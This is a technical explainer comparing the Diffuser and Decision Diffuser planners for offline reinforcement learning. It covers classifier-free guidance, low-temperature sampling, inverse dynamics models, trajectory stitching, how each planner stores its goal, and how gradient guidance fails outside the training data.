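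### Training with and without the label

Each recorded trajectory has a label y, its return scaled to between 0 and 1. For example, if the best return in the data is 3,600, a trajectory with a return of 1,800 gets the label 1,800 / 3,600 = 0.5. A small network turns y into a list of 128 numbers, which enters every block of the denoiser along with a similar list for the noise level. The denoiser has the same kind of convolutional structure as Diffuser's.

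During training, Ajay and colleagues drop the return label from each example with probability 0.25 and replace its 128-number embedding with zeros. (This differs from a return of 0, which the small network embeds like any other label.) The same denoiser therefore learns to estimate the noise both in a trajectory with return y, written ε_θ(τⁱ, y, i), and in a trajectory whose return is unknown, written ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i). The second estimate corresponds to the trajectory prior, as does the output of Diffuser's denoiser.

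The full loss has one term for the denoiser and one for the inverse dynamics model, written here as f_ψ:

L(θ, ψ) = E‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, y′, i)‖² + E‖aₜ − f_ψ(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)‖²

In the first term, y′ is the label, replaced by the blank ∅ a quarter of the time. The second term needs only single transitions. The two terms share no weights, so they are separate supervised problems trained at the same time. Training takes 2 million steps on batches of 32. Besides returns, Ajay and colleagues trained on labels for constraints and skills, which they could combine when planning.

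### Extrapolating beyond the label

The simplest way to plan is to set y = 1, the top of the scale, and denoise with the conditional prediction alone. Ajay and colleagues expected suboptimal behaviour in the data to make the resulting plans worse, but they do not explain how. An ideal model conditioned on the best return would not be affected by the worse trajectories. A real network, however, is trained on few examples with labels near 1, so its output there depends partly on what it learned from labels of 0.7 or 0.8.

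They therefore use classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans developed for images. The planner makes both predictions and multiplies the difference between them by the guidance weight:

ε̂ = ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i) + ω[ε_θ(τⁱ, y, i) − ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i)]

Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.50 for one entry of the plan without the label and 0.40 with it. A weight of 0 gives 0.50, which is unguided sampling, and a weight of 1 gives 0.40, which is plain conditioning. A weight of 1.6 gives 0.34, which lies beyond both predictions. Decision Diffuser uses a weight of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the task, so it always extrapolates.

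Some papers count from 0 instead. They write the same rule as

ε̂ = (1 + w)ε_θ(τⁱ, y, i) − wε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i), with w = ω − 1

In that convention plain conditioning is w = 0, and Decision Diffuser's range becomes 0.2 to 0.8.

A weight of 1.8 sharpens the distribution of plans fairly mildly compared with plain conditioning. Dividing the bracketed difference by −√(1 − ᾱᵢ) turns it into a difference between two scores, ∇ log p(τⁱ | y) − ∇ log p(τⁱ). By Bayes' rule this equals ∇ log p(y | τⁱ), so the planner samples roughly from a tilted distribution with h(τ) = p(y | τ)^ω. Suppose two plans are equally common in the data, and runs containing the first earned the top label 60% of the time, against 30% for the second. Plain conditioning generates the first plan in 67% of samples. A weight of 1.2 raises this to 70%, and a weight of 1.8 raises it to 78%.

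With ω = 1 the steering is exact in principle, because the conditional prediction estimates the true score of noisy trajectories with label y. It therefore avoids the averaging error in Diffuser's guide. Larger weights introduce a similar error. Exact steering would raise p(y | τ) to the power ω for each clean trajectory τ that could have produced the noisy one and then average the results, whereas classifier-free guidance averages p(y | τ) first and then raises the average to the power ω.

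The original experiments don't make clear how much the extrapolation helps, because Ajay and colleagues compare classifier-free guidance with Diffuser's method but not with a weight of 1. Some evidence comes from a very different task, sharing out time slots in a wireless network. For this task, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused most of the recipe in *Conditional Diffusion Model with OOD Mitigation as High-Dimensional Offline Resource Allocation Planner*, including the label dropout of 0.25 and a weight of 1.6. When they varied the weight, the planner reached similar average rewards in every case after enough training. The choice may matter more on D4RL. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* reports that a fixed target return of 1 can produce unrealistic or unstable plans, so its experiments tuned the target between 0.5 and 1.5 for each task and the weight between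 1 and 6.

### Decision Diffuser's planning loop

Algorithm 1 of the Decision Diffuser paper runs as follows, with h for the history of recent states and κ for a temperature factor of 0.5:

```
 1  while the task is unfinished:
 2      observe the state s; add it to h, which keeps the last 20 states
 3      fill τᴺ with Gaussian noise of variance κ
 4      for i = N, …, 1:
 5          overwrite the first columns of τⁱ with h
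 6          ε̂ ← ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i) + ω[ε_θ(τⁱ, y, i) − ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i)]
 7          compute the mean μ and covariance Σⁱ from τⁱ and ε̂
 8          draw τⁱ⁻¹ from 𝒩(μ, κΣⁱ)
 9      take the current state sₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁ from τ⁰
10      carry out the action f_ψ(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)
```

Lines 1 to 3 start a new plan for every action, as Diffuser does. Diffuser fixes only the current state, whereas line 5 fixes a history of up to 20 states, including the current one. The locomotion plans have 100 columns, so 80 are left to generate once the history is full. In a fully observed environment the current state should be enough to plan from, and Meng and colleagues fix only that one. Ajay and colleagues do not report what effect the 19 past states have.

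Line 4 loops over N = 100 noise levels. At each level, the planner evaluates the denoiser twice in line 6, once with the target return and once without, so each action takes 200 evaluations but needs no gradients. The target stays at y = 1 throughout the task, however much reward is still available.

Line 7 puts ε̂ into the usual formula for the denoising mean. The target return therefore acts through the predicted noise, without a separate shift of the mean like Diffuser's. Line 8 samples the next, cleaner plan with less randomness than the standard procedure. After the last denoising step, lines 9 and 10 use only two adjacent states of the plan. The action depends directly on just one of the 80 generated states, and the planner discards the rest before planning again.

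On Hopper medium-expert, generating a plan with 100 denoising steps took 1.26 seconds on average. By reusing the previous plan, as Diffuser can, Ajay and colleagues cut this to 40 steps and 0.48 seconds without any loss in performance. The loss was minimal with 20 steps (0.21 seconds) and below 20% with 5 steps (0.06 seconds).

### Low-temperature sampling

The factor κ in lines 3 and 8 makes this low-temperature sampling. With κ = 0.5, each draw has half the usual variance, or about 71% of the usual standard deviation, so samples stay closer to the most likely ones under the model. Ajay and colleagues see this as complementing classifier-free guidance, since the guidance weight moves plans towards high returns while the lower temperature keeps out unlikely variations.

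On Hopper medium-expert, the D4RL score was 104.3 at temperature κ = 0, 111.8 at κ = 0.5 and 107.1 at κ = 1. At κ = 0 the planner starts from an array of zeros and adds no noise, so the same history always leads to the same plan. This lowers the score by 7.5 points compared with κ = 0.5.

It is less certain that 0.5 beats ordinary sampling. The scores have uncertainties of 1.6 and 3.5, and if these are standard errors, as in the paper's main tables, the 4.7-point gap could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that ordinary sampling is less consistent, which was the paper's main criticism of it. All of these results come from one dataset, which contains many expert runs.

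Later planners lower the sampling temperature mostly for actions. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* recommends a planner that samples states at the full temperature of 1 and actions at 0.5. The planner draws 50 plans and picks the best, so it probably benefits from variety among them. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) also samples actions at 0.5.

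### Leaving actions out of the diffusion

Ajay and colleagues give two reasons for generating only states. First, actions are often discrete, and Gaussian noise is poorly suited to discrete data. Second, continuous actions are often joint torques, which can change abruptly between steps even when the resulting positions change smoothly, and abrupt changes make a sequence harder for a diffusion model to learn.

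To test the second reason, they used a simulated gripper that has to push a red cube onto a green circle. Under torque control, an action sets three joint torques. Under position control, it sets two changes in the gripper's position and one in its angle, which makes the action sequences much smoother. For each type of control, they collected a million transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour and trained two return-conditioned planners. One generated states and actions together, and the other was Decision Diffuser. They made the same comparison on three Hopper datasets.

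| Task | States and actions generated together | States only, actions from inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Block push, position control (% success) | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| Block push, torque control (% success) | 71.8 | 84.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert (D4RL score) | 111.3 | 111.8 |
| Hopper medium (D4RL score) | 66.3 | 79.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay (D4RL score) | 76.5 | 100.0 |

The block-push result is good evidence for the explanation. Both action types have three numbers, so action size cannot explain the 13-point gap that appears only with torques. The gap is about three times its standard error, but it does not hold in every environment. Ajay and colleagues also found that Decision Diffuser's lead over other methods vanished when they made the block-push dynamics more random.

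*What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* repeated the comparison with planners that use selection instead of a target return. Separate and joint actions performed about equally in Maze2D, but separate actions were clearly better in Kitchen and AntMaze. The paper attributes this advantage to the larger number of action dimensions, which may well add to the effect of jagged torques. On Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand with about 30 joints, the averages were close, at 69.5 for separate actions and 67.9 for joint actions. Separate actions scored 12 points higher on expert recordings of hammering, but 14 points lower on a mixture of human and imitated door-opening.

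Meng and colleagues show how the design handles discrete actions. Their planner assigns 16 network nodes to 40 slots, which allows about 10⁴⁸ assignments. The diffusion model generates only the nodes' queue lengths and similar quantities. The inverse dynamics model then fills the slots one at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones.

This approach also needs an inverse dynamics model, which can fail separately from the planner. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot whose planner produced a sound route through a maze, but the robot got stuck because the inverse dynamics model could not carry out a right turn. In discussing combined conditions, Ajay and colleagues warn that the model can give wrong actions when two consecutive planned states do not resemble a recorded transition. The same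 risk would apply to a plan that a high guidance weight has pushed away from the data.

Another objection, from *DPDP* (2026), is that when several actions could lead from one state to the next, a model fitted to the recordings favours the most common one, even if another would bring a higher return later. In the same situation, Decision Diffuser's squared-error loss is minimised by predicting the average of the recorded actions, which may not produce the transition at all. Neither problem arises when only one action produces the transition. Using a small diffusion model as the inverse dynamics model can avoid the averaging, but *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* found that it performed about as well as an ordinary network.

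### The case for avoiding value functions

Ajay and colleagues wanted to get good behaviour from mixed data without estimating values. Methods like Q-learning combine a network that approximates values, data from a different policy, and training targets that contain the network's own estimates. This combination, known as the deadly triad, can make training unstable. Constraints that keep an offline policy near its data limit this instability, but they need tuning. A planner that follows a Q-network's gradient will also move towards actions whose value the network overestimates. Conditioning on recorded returns avoids both problems.

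The worry about misleading gradients applies to Diffuser, but another part of this argument does not. Ajay and colleagues write that guiding by return would require a Q-function and a complex dynamic programming procedure to learn it. Diffuser's guide instead learns by regression on recorded returns, so it also avoids the deadly triad.

They call the two kinds of guidance equivalent in theory, but they also expect a conditional model to generate better conditional samples because its training already includes the condition. In their view, this keeps the sampling procedure the same in planning as in training. That is true of plain conditioning, but with a weight above 1, the planner uses an extrapolated prediction that was never tested in training.

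Doing without value estimates also has a drawback. A recorded return includes the effects of any mistakes later in the run, so it does not show what a better continuation from the same state would have earned. Dynamic programming works this out by computing the values of later states first and using them to compute the values of earlier ones. Ajay and colleagues hypothesise that classifier-free guidance with low-temperature sampling implicitly does something equivalent.

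### From A to B to C

Their demonstration uses an open version of Maze2D, where the reward at each step is the negative distance to a point C. The dataset has 500 trajectories from A to B and 500 from B to C, each at most 50 steps long. None goes from A to C. At test time the agent starts at A and has to reach C as quickly as possible. A figure shows Decision Diffuser joining the two kinds of trajectory along nearly straight lines.

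This shows stitching, but it is weak evidence of dynamic programming. Every recording that starts at A goes to B, and every one that starts at B goes to C, so a planner could also reach C by imitating the recordings without using returns. The labels also help little. Suppose the three points lie on a line, one unit apart. The average reward is then about −1.5 from A to B and −0.5 from B to C, so the high labels all belong to trajectories that start at B. The labels on the A-to-B trajectories don't indicate that C can be reached through B.

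*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) tested this alternative explanation on simpler policies, which choose one action at a time. In its easy dataset, some trajectories lead upwards from the start and others lead from the left side to the goal. A policy conditioned on the state and a target return did almost as well as methods based on dynamic programming. A harder dataset added distracting trajectories from the start, and the same policy then did no better than imitating the best recorded runs. The paper concludes that the return did not cause the stitching in the easy dataset, where the policy just defaulted to the recorded behaviour. The A-B-C maze resembles the easy dataset because it has no distracting trajectories.

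Joining the trajectories is still notable. On the easy dataset, a decision transformer, which predicts actions from the target return and the preceding states, always reproduced the recorded trajectories from the start and never joined two. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) constructs a case in which such a model fails even though the environment is deterministic and the data contain every action in every state. The argument depends on an assumption about how the model generalises to new trajectories. Decision Diffuser also normally receives a history, yet it got past B in the open maze.

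Its network may explain why. O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025), in *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, distinguish stitching from selecting a recorded trajectory, and argue that stitching requires each state of the plan to depend mainly on its neighbours. They trained planners for a robot arm on movements forming a cross, then tested them on combinations of start and end that were not in the data. The mismatch between the plan's endpoints and the required ones was 0.16 for a convolutional network with inpainted endpoints, 0.71 when the whole network received the start and end directly, and 1.73 when a transformer received them directly.

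Decision Diffuser combines elements of both designs, inpainting the history but feeding the return to every part of the plan. By O'Mahoney and colleagues' reasoning, conditioning on the return this way could make the planner favour whole recorded trajectories over new combinations, though their experiments did not include returns. The effect may be small, because a single number identifies a trajectory much less closely than a start and an end do.

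Walls and longer routes make stitching much harder. Luo and colleagues compared Decision Diffuser with their own method, which generates short overlapping plans and joins them, in three mazes. Each recording stayed within one small region, and neighbouring regions overlapped by a single block. Decision Diffuser reached the goal in 0%, 30% and 0% of attempts in the small, medium and large mazes, while their method always succeeded. These tasks specified a goal state rather than a target return and required longer routes than any in the data, so they do not directly test the dynamic programming hypothesis. A direct test would add recordings that lead from A to somewhere other than B, and check whether a higher target return makes the planner choose B more often.

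## Where each planner stores its goal

Diffuser's goal is stored in the guide, a function outside the denoising network that predicts a plan's return. Decision Diffuser takes its goal as an input to the denoising network, whose weights determine what that input means. This difference affects what a user can change after training and what kind of goal they can set. The guide's gradient moves a plan toward higher predicted return, whereas a return label specifies a particular amount.

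### A function outside the network, or an input to it

Suppose the owner of a walking robot wants it to use less energy. With Diffuser, the owner can keep the denoising network and either train a new guide to predict energy use from the same recordings or write a formula for energy use and take its gradient. Decision Diffuser's denoising network was trained on returns computed from the old reward, so the owner has to recompute the return of every recording and retrain the network, and can keep only the inverse dynamics model.

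A guide is also easier to examine than a target return. Its weights are as hard to read as any other network's, but anyone can give it two plans and see which one it rates higher. A target return of 1 only means "the best return in the data" under whatever reward produced the labels. A planner trained on labels for speed and one trained on labels for energy saved would both receive the same 1.

Part of a goal can be recovered from the weights. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) compares an ordinary planner with an expert one and trains a third network so that its gradient matches the difference between their outputs. This network is a relative reward function, which rates plans by how much more likely the expert is to generate them than the ordinary planner. In principle, the same procedure would work on the difference between Decision Diffuser's predictions with and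 without a label.

| Change after training | Goal in a guide | Goal in a label |
|---|---|---|
| Steer more or less strongly | Change the guidance weight | Change the guidance weight |
| Ask for a lower return | Use a guide that penalises distance from a target | Lower the label |
| Use a new reward | Swap in a new guide | Relabel the recordings and retrain |
| Combine several goals | Add their gradients | Add their noise differences, if training included each label |

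If the goal is a location, either planner can store it in the plan itself through inpainting. Janner and colleagues tested this in mazes where the goal changed at the start of every episode. Diffuser needed no retraining and averaged a score of 129.4, compared with 119.5 when the goal was fixed. The value-based method IQL, retrained to take the goal as an input, averaged 16.9.

### The gradient inside a label

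In Appendix K of their paper, Ajay and colleagues call classifier-free guidance and guidance by a Q-function theoretically equivalent. Bayes' rule shows how much of this claim holds. It turns the score difference that Decision Diffuser amplifies into a single gradient, because p(y) does not depend on the plan:

∇ log p(τⁱ | y) − ∇ log p(τⁱ) = ∇ log p(y | τⁱ)

The right side is the gradient of a classifier that predicts the label from the noisy plan. Nobody has trained such a classifier, and Metzer, Elad and colleagues call it the implicit classifier in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026). An ideal conditional network and an ideal classifier for the same label would therefore steer identically.

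A Q-function is not a classifier for the label y, however, and neither is Diffuser's guide. Both predict an average return. To compare the two kinds of steering, suppose that the return of a plan τ is normally distributed with mean m(τ) and a constant variance s². Then

log p(y | τ) = −(y − m(τ))² / (2s²) + constant

∇ log p(y | τ) = [(y − m(τ)) / s²] ∇m(τ)

A value guide supplies the gradient ∇m, which pushes the predicted return upwards however good the plan already is. Conditioning on a return multiplies this gradient by a factor that depends on how far the plan's predicted return is from the target. With a target of 1 and s = 0.1, the factor is 50 for a plan with a predicted return of 0.5 and 10 for a plan at 0.9. It is 0 at 1 and −10 at 1.1, where the steering pushes the predicted return back down.

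Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* that the same formula holds for noisy samples when the data are Gaussian and the reward is linear with added noise. In this case, m is the expected reward after denoising, and the variance includes the remaining uncertainty about the clean sample.

If the variance differs between plans, the two methods can disagree about direction as well as strength. The gradient then has a second term,

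[((y − m)² / s² − 1) / s] ∇s

which favours plans with more variable returns whenever the target is more than one standard deviation from the prediction. Two plans may have the same average return, but the riskier one is more likely to have produced a very high one. A label can therefore favour a gamble where a guide that predicts averages would be indifferent.

Changing the label can restore the equivalence. Diffuser's derivation uses an imaginary optimality variable, which equals 1 with probability exp(J(τ)). If the recordings were labeled with this variable, classifier-free guidance would target p(τ)exp(ωJ(τ)), the same distribution as Diffuser. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, apply a related idea to rewards in general. They train a score on data reweighted by reward and steer with the difference between this score and the original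 one. This stores the goal in a network's weights, as in Decision Diffuser, but the goal is more reward instead of a set amount.

Gradient guidance can also steer toward a target reward. Guo and colleagues use the gradient of the squared difference between the target and the predicted reward, without training the denoiser on labels. The choice between seeking a higher reward and seeking a target reward is therefore separate from the choice of where to store that goal, although Diffuser and Decision Diffuser differ in both.

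### A plan with some luck in its return

To make the difference exact, suppose a plan is a single number x drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its return is y = x + luck, where luck is an independent draw from the same distribution. The plan's expected return is then x.

Tilting the prior by exp(bx) gives

p(x) exp(bx) ∝ exp(−x²/2 + bx) ∝ exp(−(x − b)²/2)

This is the normal distribution N(b, 1). Doubling b doubles the average return, and there is no value at which it levels off.

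For a target y with guidance weight w, the tilt is p(y | x)ʷ, and

p(x) p(y | x)ʷ ∝ exp(−x²/2 − w(y − x)²/2)

This is a normal distribution with mean wy/(1 + w) and variance 1/(1 + w). For a target of y = 3, the mean is 1.5 at w = 1 and 2.4 at w = 4. It approaches 3 as the weight w grows, but never passes it.

At w = 1, the planner achieves only half the return it is conditioned on, even when the method works correctly. Among recordings with a return of 3, the plan contributed 1.5 on average and good luck contributed the other 1.5. The planner can reproduce only the plan's share. A weight of 4 treats the evidence as though the plan had earned a return of 3 on four independent occasions, which would make luck a less likely explanation.

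Raising the target also works in this formula. An average of 3 at w = 1 needs a target of 6, but only about one recording in 90,000 would reach a return of 6, while about one in 60 would reach 3. A network would therefore have very few examples of such high returns to learn from.

If the target is y = b/w and the weight w shrinks towards 0, the target becomes a direction and the distribution approaches N(b, 1), exactly what the value tilt gives for the same b. With a weight of 0.01 and a target of 300, the mean is 2.97 and the variance is 0.99. In this sense, value guidance amounts to conditioning very weakly on an impossibly high return. The equivalence has little practical use because no network has been trained on labels of 300.

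*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) reports the same dependence on the target with a more complicated reward. In a simulation with 64-dimensional data, the average reward of generated samples rose almost in proportion to the target while the target was small. Raising the target further eventually lowered the reward, as the samples moved away from the data.

### What guided sampling produces

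These normal distributions are the intended results for clean plans. Sampling adds the steering term one noise level at a time, which in general does not produce the intended distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove this for classifier-free guidance in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, using an exactly solvable example that matches the one above with a target of 0 and all variances doubled.

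Halving their variances gives the figures in brackets below, which are the same for any target. The means come from solving the same equations for a target of 3. All the figures assume perfect networks and very many small denoising steps.

| Guidance weight | Intended mean (variance) | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 (0.50) | 1.50 (0.50) | 1.50 (0.50) |
| 1.8 | 1.93 (0.36) | 2.14 (0.32) | 2.28 (0.29) |
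| 4 | 2.40 (0.20) | 2.81 (0.14) | 3.33 (0.06) |

The random sampler adds fresh noise at each step, as both planners do, while the deterministic sampler adds none after the start. Their results agree at w = 1, where there is no extrapolation. At w = 4, both produce plans that are too similar, and the deterministic sampler also overshoots the target, which the mean of the intended distribution cannot do.

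The random sampler misses the intended mean by only about 0.2 at a weight of 1.8, the highest that Decision Diffuser uses. Decision Diffuser also halves the variance of each draw, so its plans would vary even less than the table shows.

Bradley and Nakkiran explain the excess sharpening by showing that, in the limit of small steps, the random sampler alternates between an ordinary denoising step towards the conditional distribution and a small random adjustment towards a sharpened distribution. The sharpened distribution has a weight of 2w − 1 instead of w, so its weight is 7 when w is 4.

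For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact distribution for general data. It is the intended one multiplied by a correction

exp(−½ w(w − 1) ∫ g² ‖conditional score − unconditional score‖² dt)

where g measures how fast noise enters the process and the integral follows the path by which the sample formed. For w above 1, the correction reduces the probability of samples whose paths pass through regions where the two scores disagree strongly. It makes no difference at w = 1. Nor does it matter if the disagreement is the same everywhere at each noise level, since it then disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

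This exception covers the value tilt in the one-number example. The steering term for exp(bx) pushes every noisy plan equally hard, so guided sampling gives exactly N(b, 1) for any b. Conditioning on a target pushes harder when the plan is further from it, and the correction matters there. The value tilt's exactness depends on the example being Gaussian. *REPA-G* (2026), which steers image generation, notes that classifier guidance in general does not target the tilted distribution exactly. Lu and colleagues showed that, for return guides, averaging over the possible clean plans causes a further error.

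Theory supports some improvement from a higher guidance weight. Jiao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data distributions, classifier-free guidance lowers the average of 1/p(y | τ) compared with plain conditioning. A plan with a 50% chance of earning the label contributes 2 to this average, while a plan with a 1% chance contributes 100. Guidance therefore helps avoid plans that would almost never earn the label. The proof covers only the label's probability and does not guarantee a higher average return.

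Metzer and colleagues show that, at any noise level, the tilted distribution achieves the largest possible increase in the average of log p(y | τ) for a given Kullback–Leibler divergence from the plain conditional distribution. Each further unit of increase adds w − 1 units of divergence. Raising w slightly above 1 therefore adds almost no divergence, while at w = 1.8 each further unit of increase adds 0.8. In experiments with image models, the usual sampler achieved a smaller increase than the tilted distribution would have at the same divergence.

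### Giving an old model new goals

A planner's goal is replaceable if one trained model can carry out several tasks. Janner and colleagues trained a Diffuser model on 10,000 block-stacking demonstrations by PDDLStream, a symbolic task planner that controlled a simulated robot arm. They then used it for three tasks: building the tallest possible tower, stacking the blocks in a specified order, and moving them into a new arrangement.

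Diffuser used no guide for building the tallest tower. For the other two block-stacking tasks, its guide combined a classifier with a handwritten formula. The classifier, trained on the demonstrations, detected whether block A was on top of block B. The formula rewarded contact between the arm and the correct block during the first 64 steps. Ajay and colleagues later ran Decision Diffuser on those two tasks, using labels for which block should be higher than which.

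| Task | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser, one constraint | Decision Diffuser, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest tower | 58.7 | – | – |
| Specified order | 45.6 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| New arrangement | 58.9 | 62.7 | 67.2 |

CQL, a value-based offline method, scored 24.4 on the tallest-tower task and 0 on the other two, even though its networks received the goal as an input. Diffuser scored 45.6 and 58.9 on those two, which is good evidence that new guides can redirect an existing model. However, all three tasks were close to the demonstrations and involved stacking the same kind of blocks.

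Decision Diffuser's 12-point lead on the specified order is nearly three times its standard error, but its 4-point lead on the new arrangement could easily be due to chance. These results show that labels can work at least as well as guides when the designer knows in advance which kinds of constraint will matter. They do not test a new kind of constraint, for which Decision Diffuser would need retraining.

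Huang and colleagues' four-legged robot is a stronger test of new goals because their rewards changed several aspects of its movement. Besides rewards for lowering the body and saving energy, they used formulas for balance, joint acceleration and leg posture. In simulation, steering one plan with the gradient reduced the penalty for poor balance from 0.768 to 0.562 and for joint acceleration from 0.349 to 0.267. On the real robot, a swinging 3.8-kilogram weight struck the body from the side. In the hardest condition, the robot withstood the blow in 90% of trials with the balance reward and constraints, compared with 60% without them.

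Their posture reward is the negative squared distance between the leg joints and a chosen position. Its gradient is zero at that position and reverses beyond it, so this guide has a target. In one posture task, however, clipping the planned joint angles to the permitted range gave a lower penalty than using the gradient (0.168 against 0.209).

Some new goals have no useful gradient. A requirement such as "the drawer is closed" may be either true or false, with no gradient to indicate which change would help. Jeon, Min and Park (2025) report in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* that ordinary gradient guidance works much less well with such constraints, with objectives that have several peaks, and with several rewards at once. Their planner first generates a varied set of plans, then uses gradients to refine parts of them.

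### Adding goals together

With separate guides, a user can combine two rewards by adding their gradients and choosing how much each one counts. Huang and colleagues combined learned and handwritten rewards this way. Adding two ideal squared-error guides gives exactly the guide that regression on the combined return would have learned, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The exact guidance for two combined rewards is not generally the sum of the exact guidance for each.

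Decision Diffuser can combine labels y₁, …, yₙ by adding their effects on the predicted noise:

ε̂ = ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i) + ω Σₖ [ε_θ(τⁱ, yₖ, i) − ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i)]

Each bracket is a rescaled gradient of log p(yₖ | τⁱ), so adding the brackets multiplies the probabilities. This is correct if the labels are independent given the noisy plan.

Ajay and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot with two concentric circles. Some of the robot's 1,000 recordings ended inside the outer circle, and the others ended outside the inner one. The planner satisfied either condition alone every time. It satisfied both together, by ending in the ring between the circles, in 91.3% of attempts.

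The two conditions are not independent in this example, which may account for some of the misses. Suppose a half-denoised plan has a 70% chance of satisfying each condition. Every end point satisfies at least one of them, so the chance of satisfying both is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. Multiplying the two probabilities, which assumes independence, gives 0.49. The error disappears as the plan becomes clean, because its end point then determines whether each condition is satisfied.

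In another experiment, Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on a simulated four-legged robot that ran with one of three gaits. Each gait had its own label, a list of three numbers with a single 1, such as (1, 0, 0) for bounding and (0, 1, 0) for pacing. They combined bounding and pacing by adding their noise differences. A separate classifier identified the resulting movement as bounding 60.1% of the time and pacing 38.5%. The planner generated a run that contained some of each gait, which isn't quite a logical "and", since a robot cannot bound and pace throughout the same run.

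Adding the labels themselves and giving the network (1, 1, 0) produced no recognisable gait. Adding the outputs works because they are approximate gradients, which can be meaningfully added. The network was never trained on (1, 1, 0), so that input had no learned meaning. A return label is safer in this respect because a target such as 0.75 lies between values that probably appeared in training.

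Subtracting a label's noise difference instead of adding it steers the planner away from that label. In the published example, block i must be higher than block j, and j must not be higher than i. This is a weak test because the first condition already implies the second.

Decision Diffuser cannot directly handle a goal of the form "either A or B". The planner would have to follow the gradient of whichever alternative the current plan fits better, which requires a measure of how well the plan fits each one. The difference between the conditional and unconditional noise predictions gives the gradient of log p(yₖ | τⁱ) but not its value. A guide also outputs a value, so two guides on a common scale could in principle be combined to handle such a goal.

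### The demonstrator's habits

Janner and colleagues describe Diffuser's prior as independent of the reward function, although they say it contains information about behaviour as well as the environment's dynamics. On the tallest-tower task, for example, Diffuser scored 58.7 with no guide because the demonstrator had been building towers, so the model had learned this goal along with the physics of blocks.

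The same effect is visible in the formula for the prior. If one policy π produced all the recordings,

p(τ) = p(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Tilting this by exp(J(τ)) gives

p̃(τ) ∝ [p(s₀) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] exp(Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + log π(aₜ | sₜ)])

The square bracket at the front contains only the environment's terms. In the exponent, the demonstrator's log probabilities act as extra rewards. If the demonstrator turned left at a junction 99% of the time, the planner samples the right-hand route equally often only if its return is higher by log 99, or about 4.6. With a guidance weight of 0.1, which Diffuser used for most locomotion datasets, the return has to be higher by about 46. The plans are therefore a compromise between the user's goal, which the guide specifies, and what the demonstrator usually did.

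A new guide also changes the plans less when the recordings are less varied. If the prior in the one-number example were N(0, σ²), the tilt exp(bx) would move its mean by bσ². With b = 3, the shift is 3 when σ = 1 but only 0.03 when σ = 0.1. The same goal therefore barely changes the plans if the demonstrator nearly always did the same thing. Decision Diffuser has the same limitation, since its labels also tilt a prior that contains the demonstrator's habits.

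Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from optimisation theory. In their analysis, guided samples converge to the solution of a regularised problem, which trades off the objective against a penalty for departing from the training data. To remove this trade-off, they also retrain the denoising network on its own guided samples. If the objective is concave, the samples then approach the best solution within the subspace that contains the data.

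Huang and colleagues retrained their planner too. They ran it in simulation, kept the runs with the highest returns and updated the denoiser with weights proportional to exp(return / T), where T is a constant. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, the planner stayed stable in 18.4% of simulated runs before this step and 98.8% after it. The retraining also varied the robot's mass, friction and motor strength, so the return weights may not explain all of the improvement.

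Huang and colleagues' robot therefore stores its goals in several places. The commanded speed is part of the observed state, which the planner holds fixed while denoising. The denoiser's weights encode the general aim of walking well, learned from both the demonstrations and the retraining. Separate functions adjust how the robot walks. The researchers changed both these functions and the commanded speed without retraining.

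## How gradient guidance fails outside the data

A guide's predictions are most reliable for plans that resemble the recordings, but guidance uses them to push plans towards returns that are rare in the recordings. The guide may predict too high a return for an unfamiliar plan, and its gradient may point the wrong way even where its predictions are accurate. A large guidance weight can also move the plan into a region where the denoising network has had no training and can't correct it.

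### Errors in the prediction and in its slope

Diffuser's guide is trained by plain regression, so its predictions for unfamiliar plans may be too low as often as too high. But during planning, guidance reintroduces the maximisation that causes problems in Q-learning, because the gradient moves plans towards high predicted returns, including overestimates.

A guide can also misjudge familiar plans. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one trajectory collects more reward within the planning horizon, while another leads to a reward of 10 beyond it. A guide that counts only rewards within the horizon steers towards the first. More training data would not fix this, because the training label leaves out the later reward.

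Accurate predictions also do not guarantee an accurate gradient, because the recordings determine a guide's slope only in the directions in which they vary. Suppose two entries of a plan, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every recording, and the return is x₁. The guides x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then all predict every recorded return exactly, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). Following the last gradient raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which breaks the equality that holds in every recording.

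Training on noisy trajectories reduces this problem because the noise makes x₁ and x₂ differ. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each entry, the guide 10x₁ − 9x₂ would typically be wrong by about 1.3, so regression would rule it out. With noise of 0.01, the error is about 0.13, which training is much less likely to correct. Even a perfect fit would still have the averaging error that Lu and colleagues identified.

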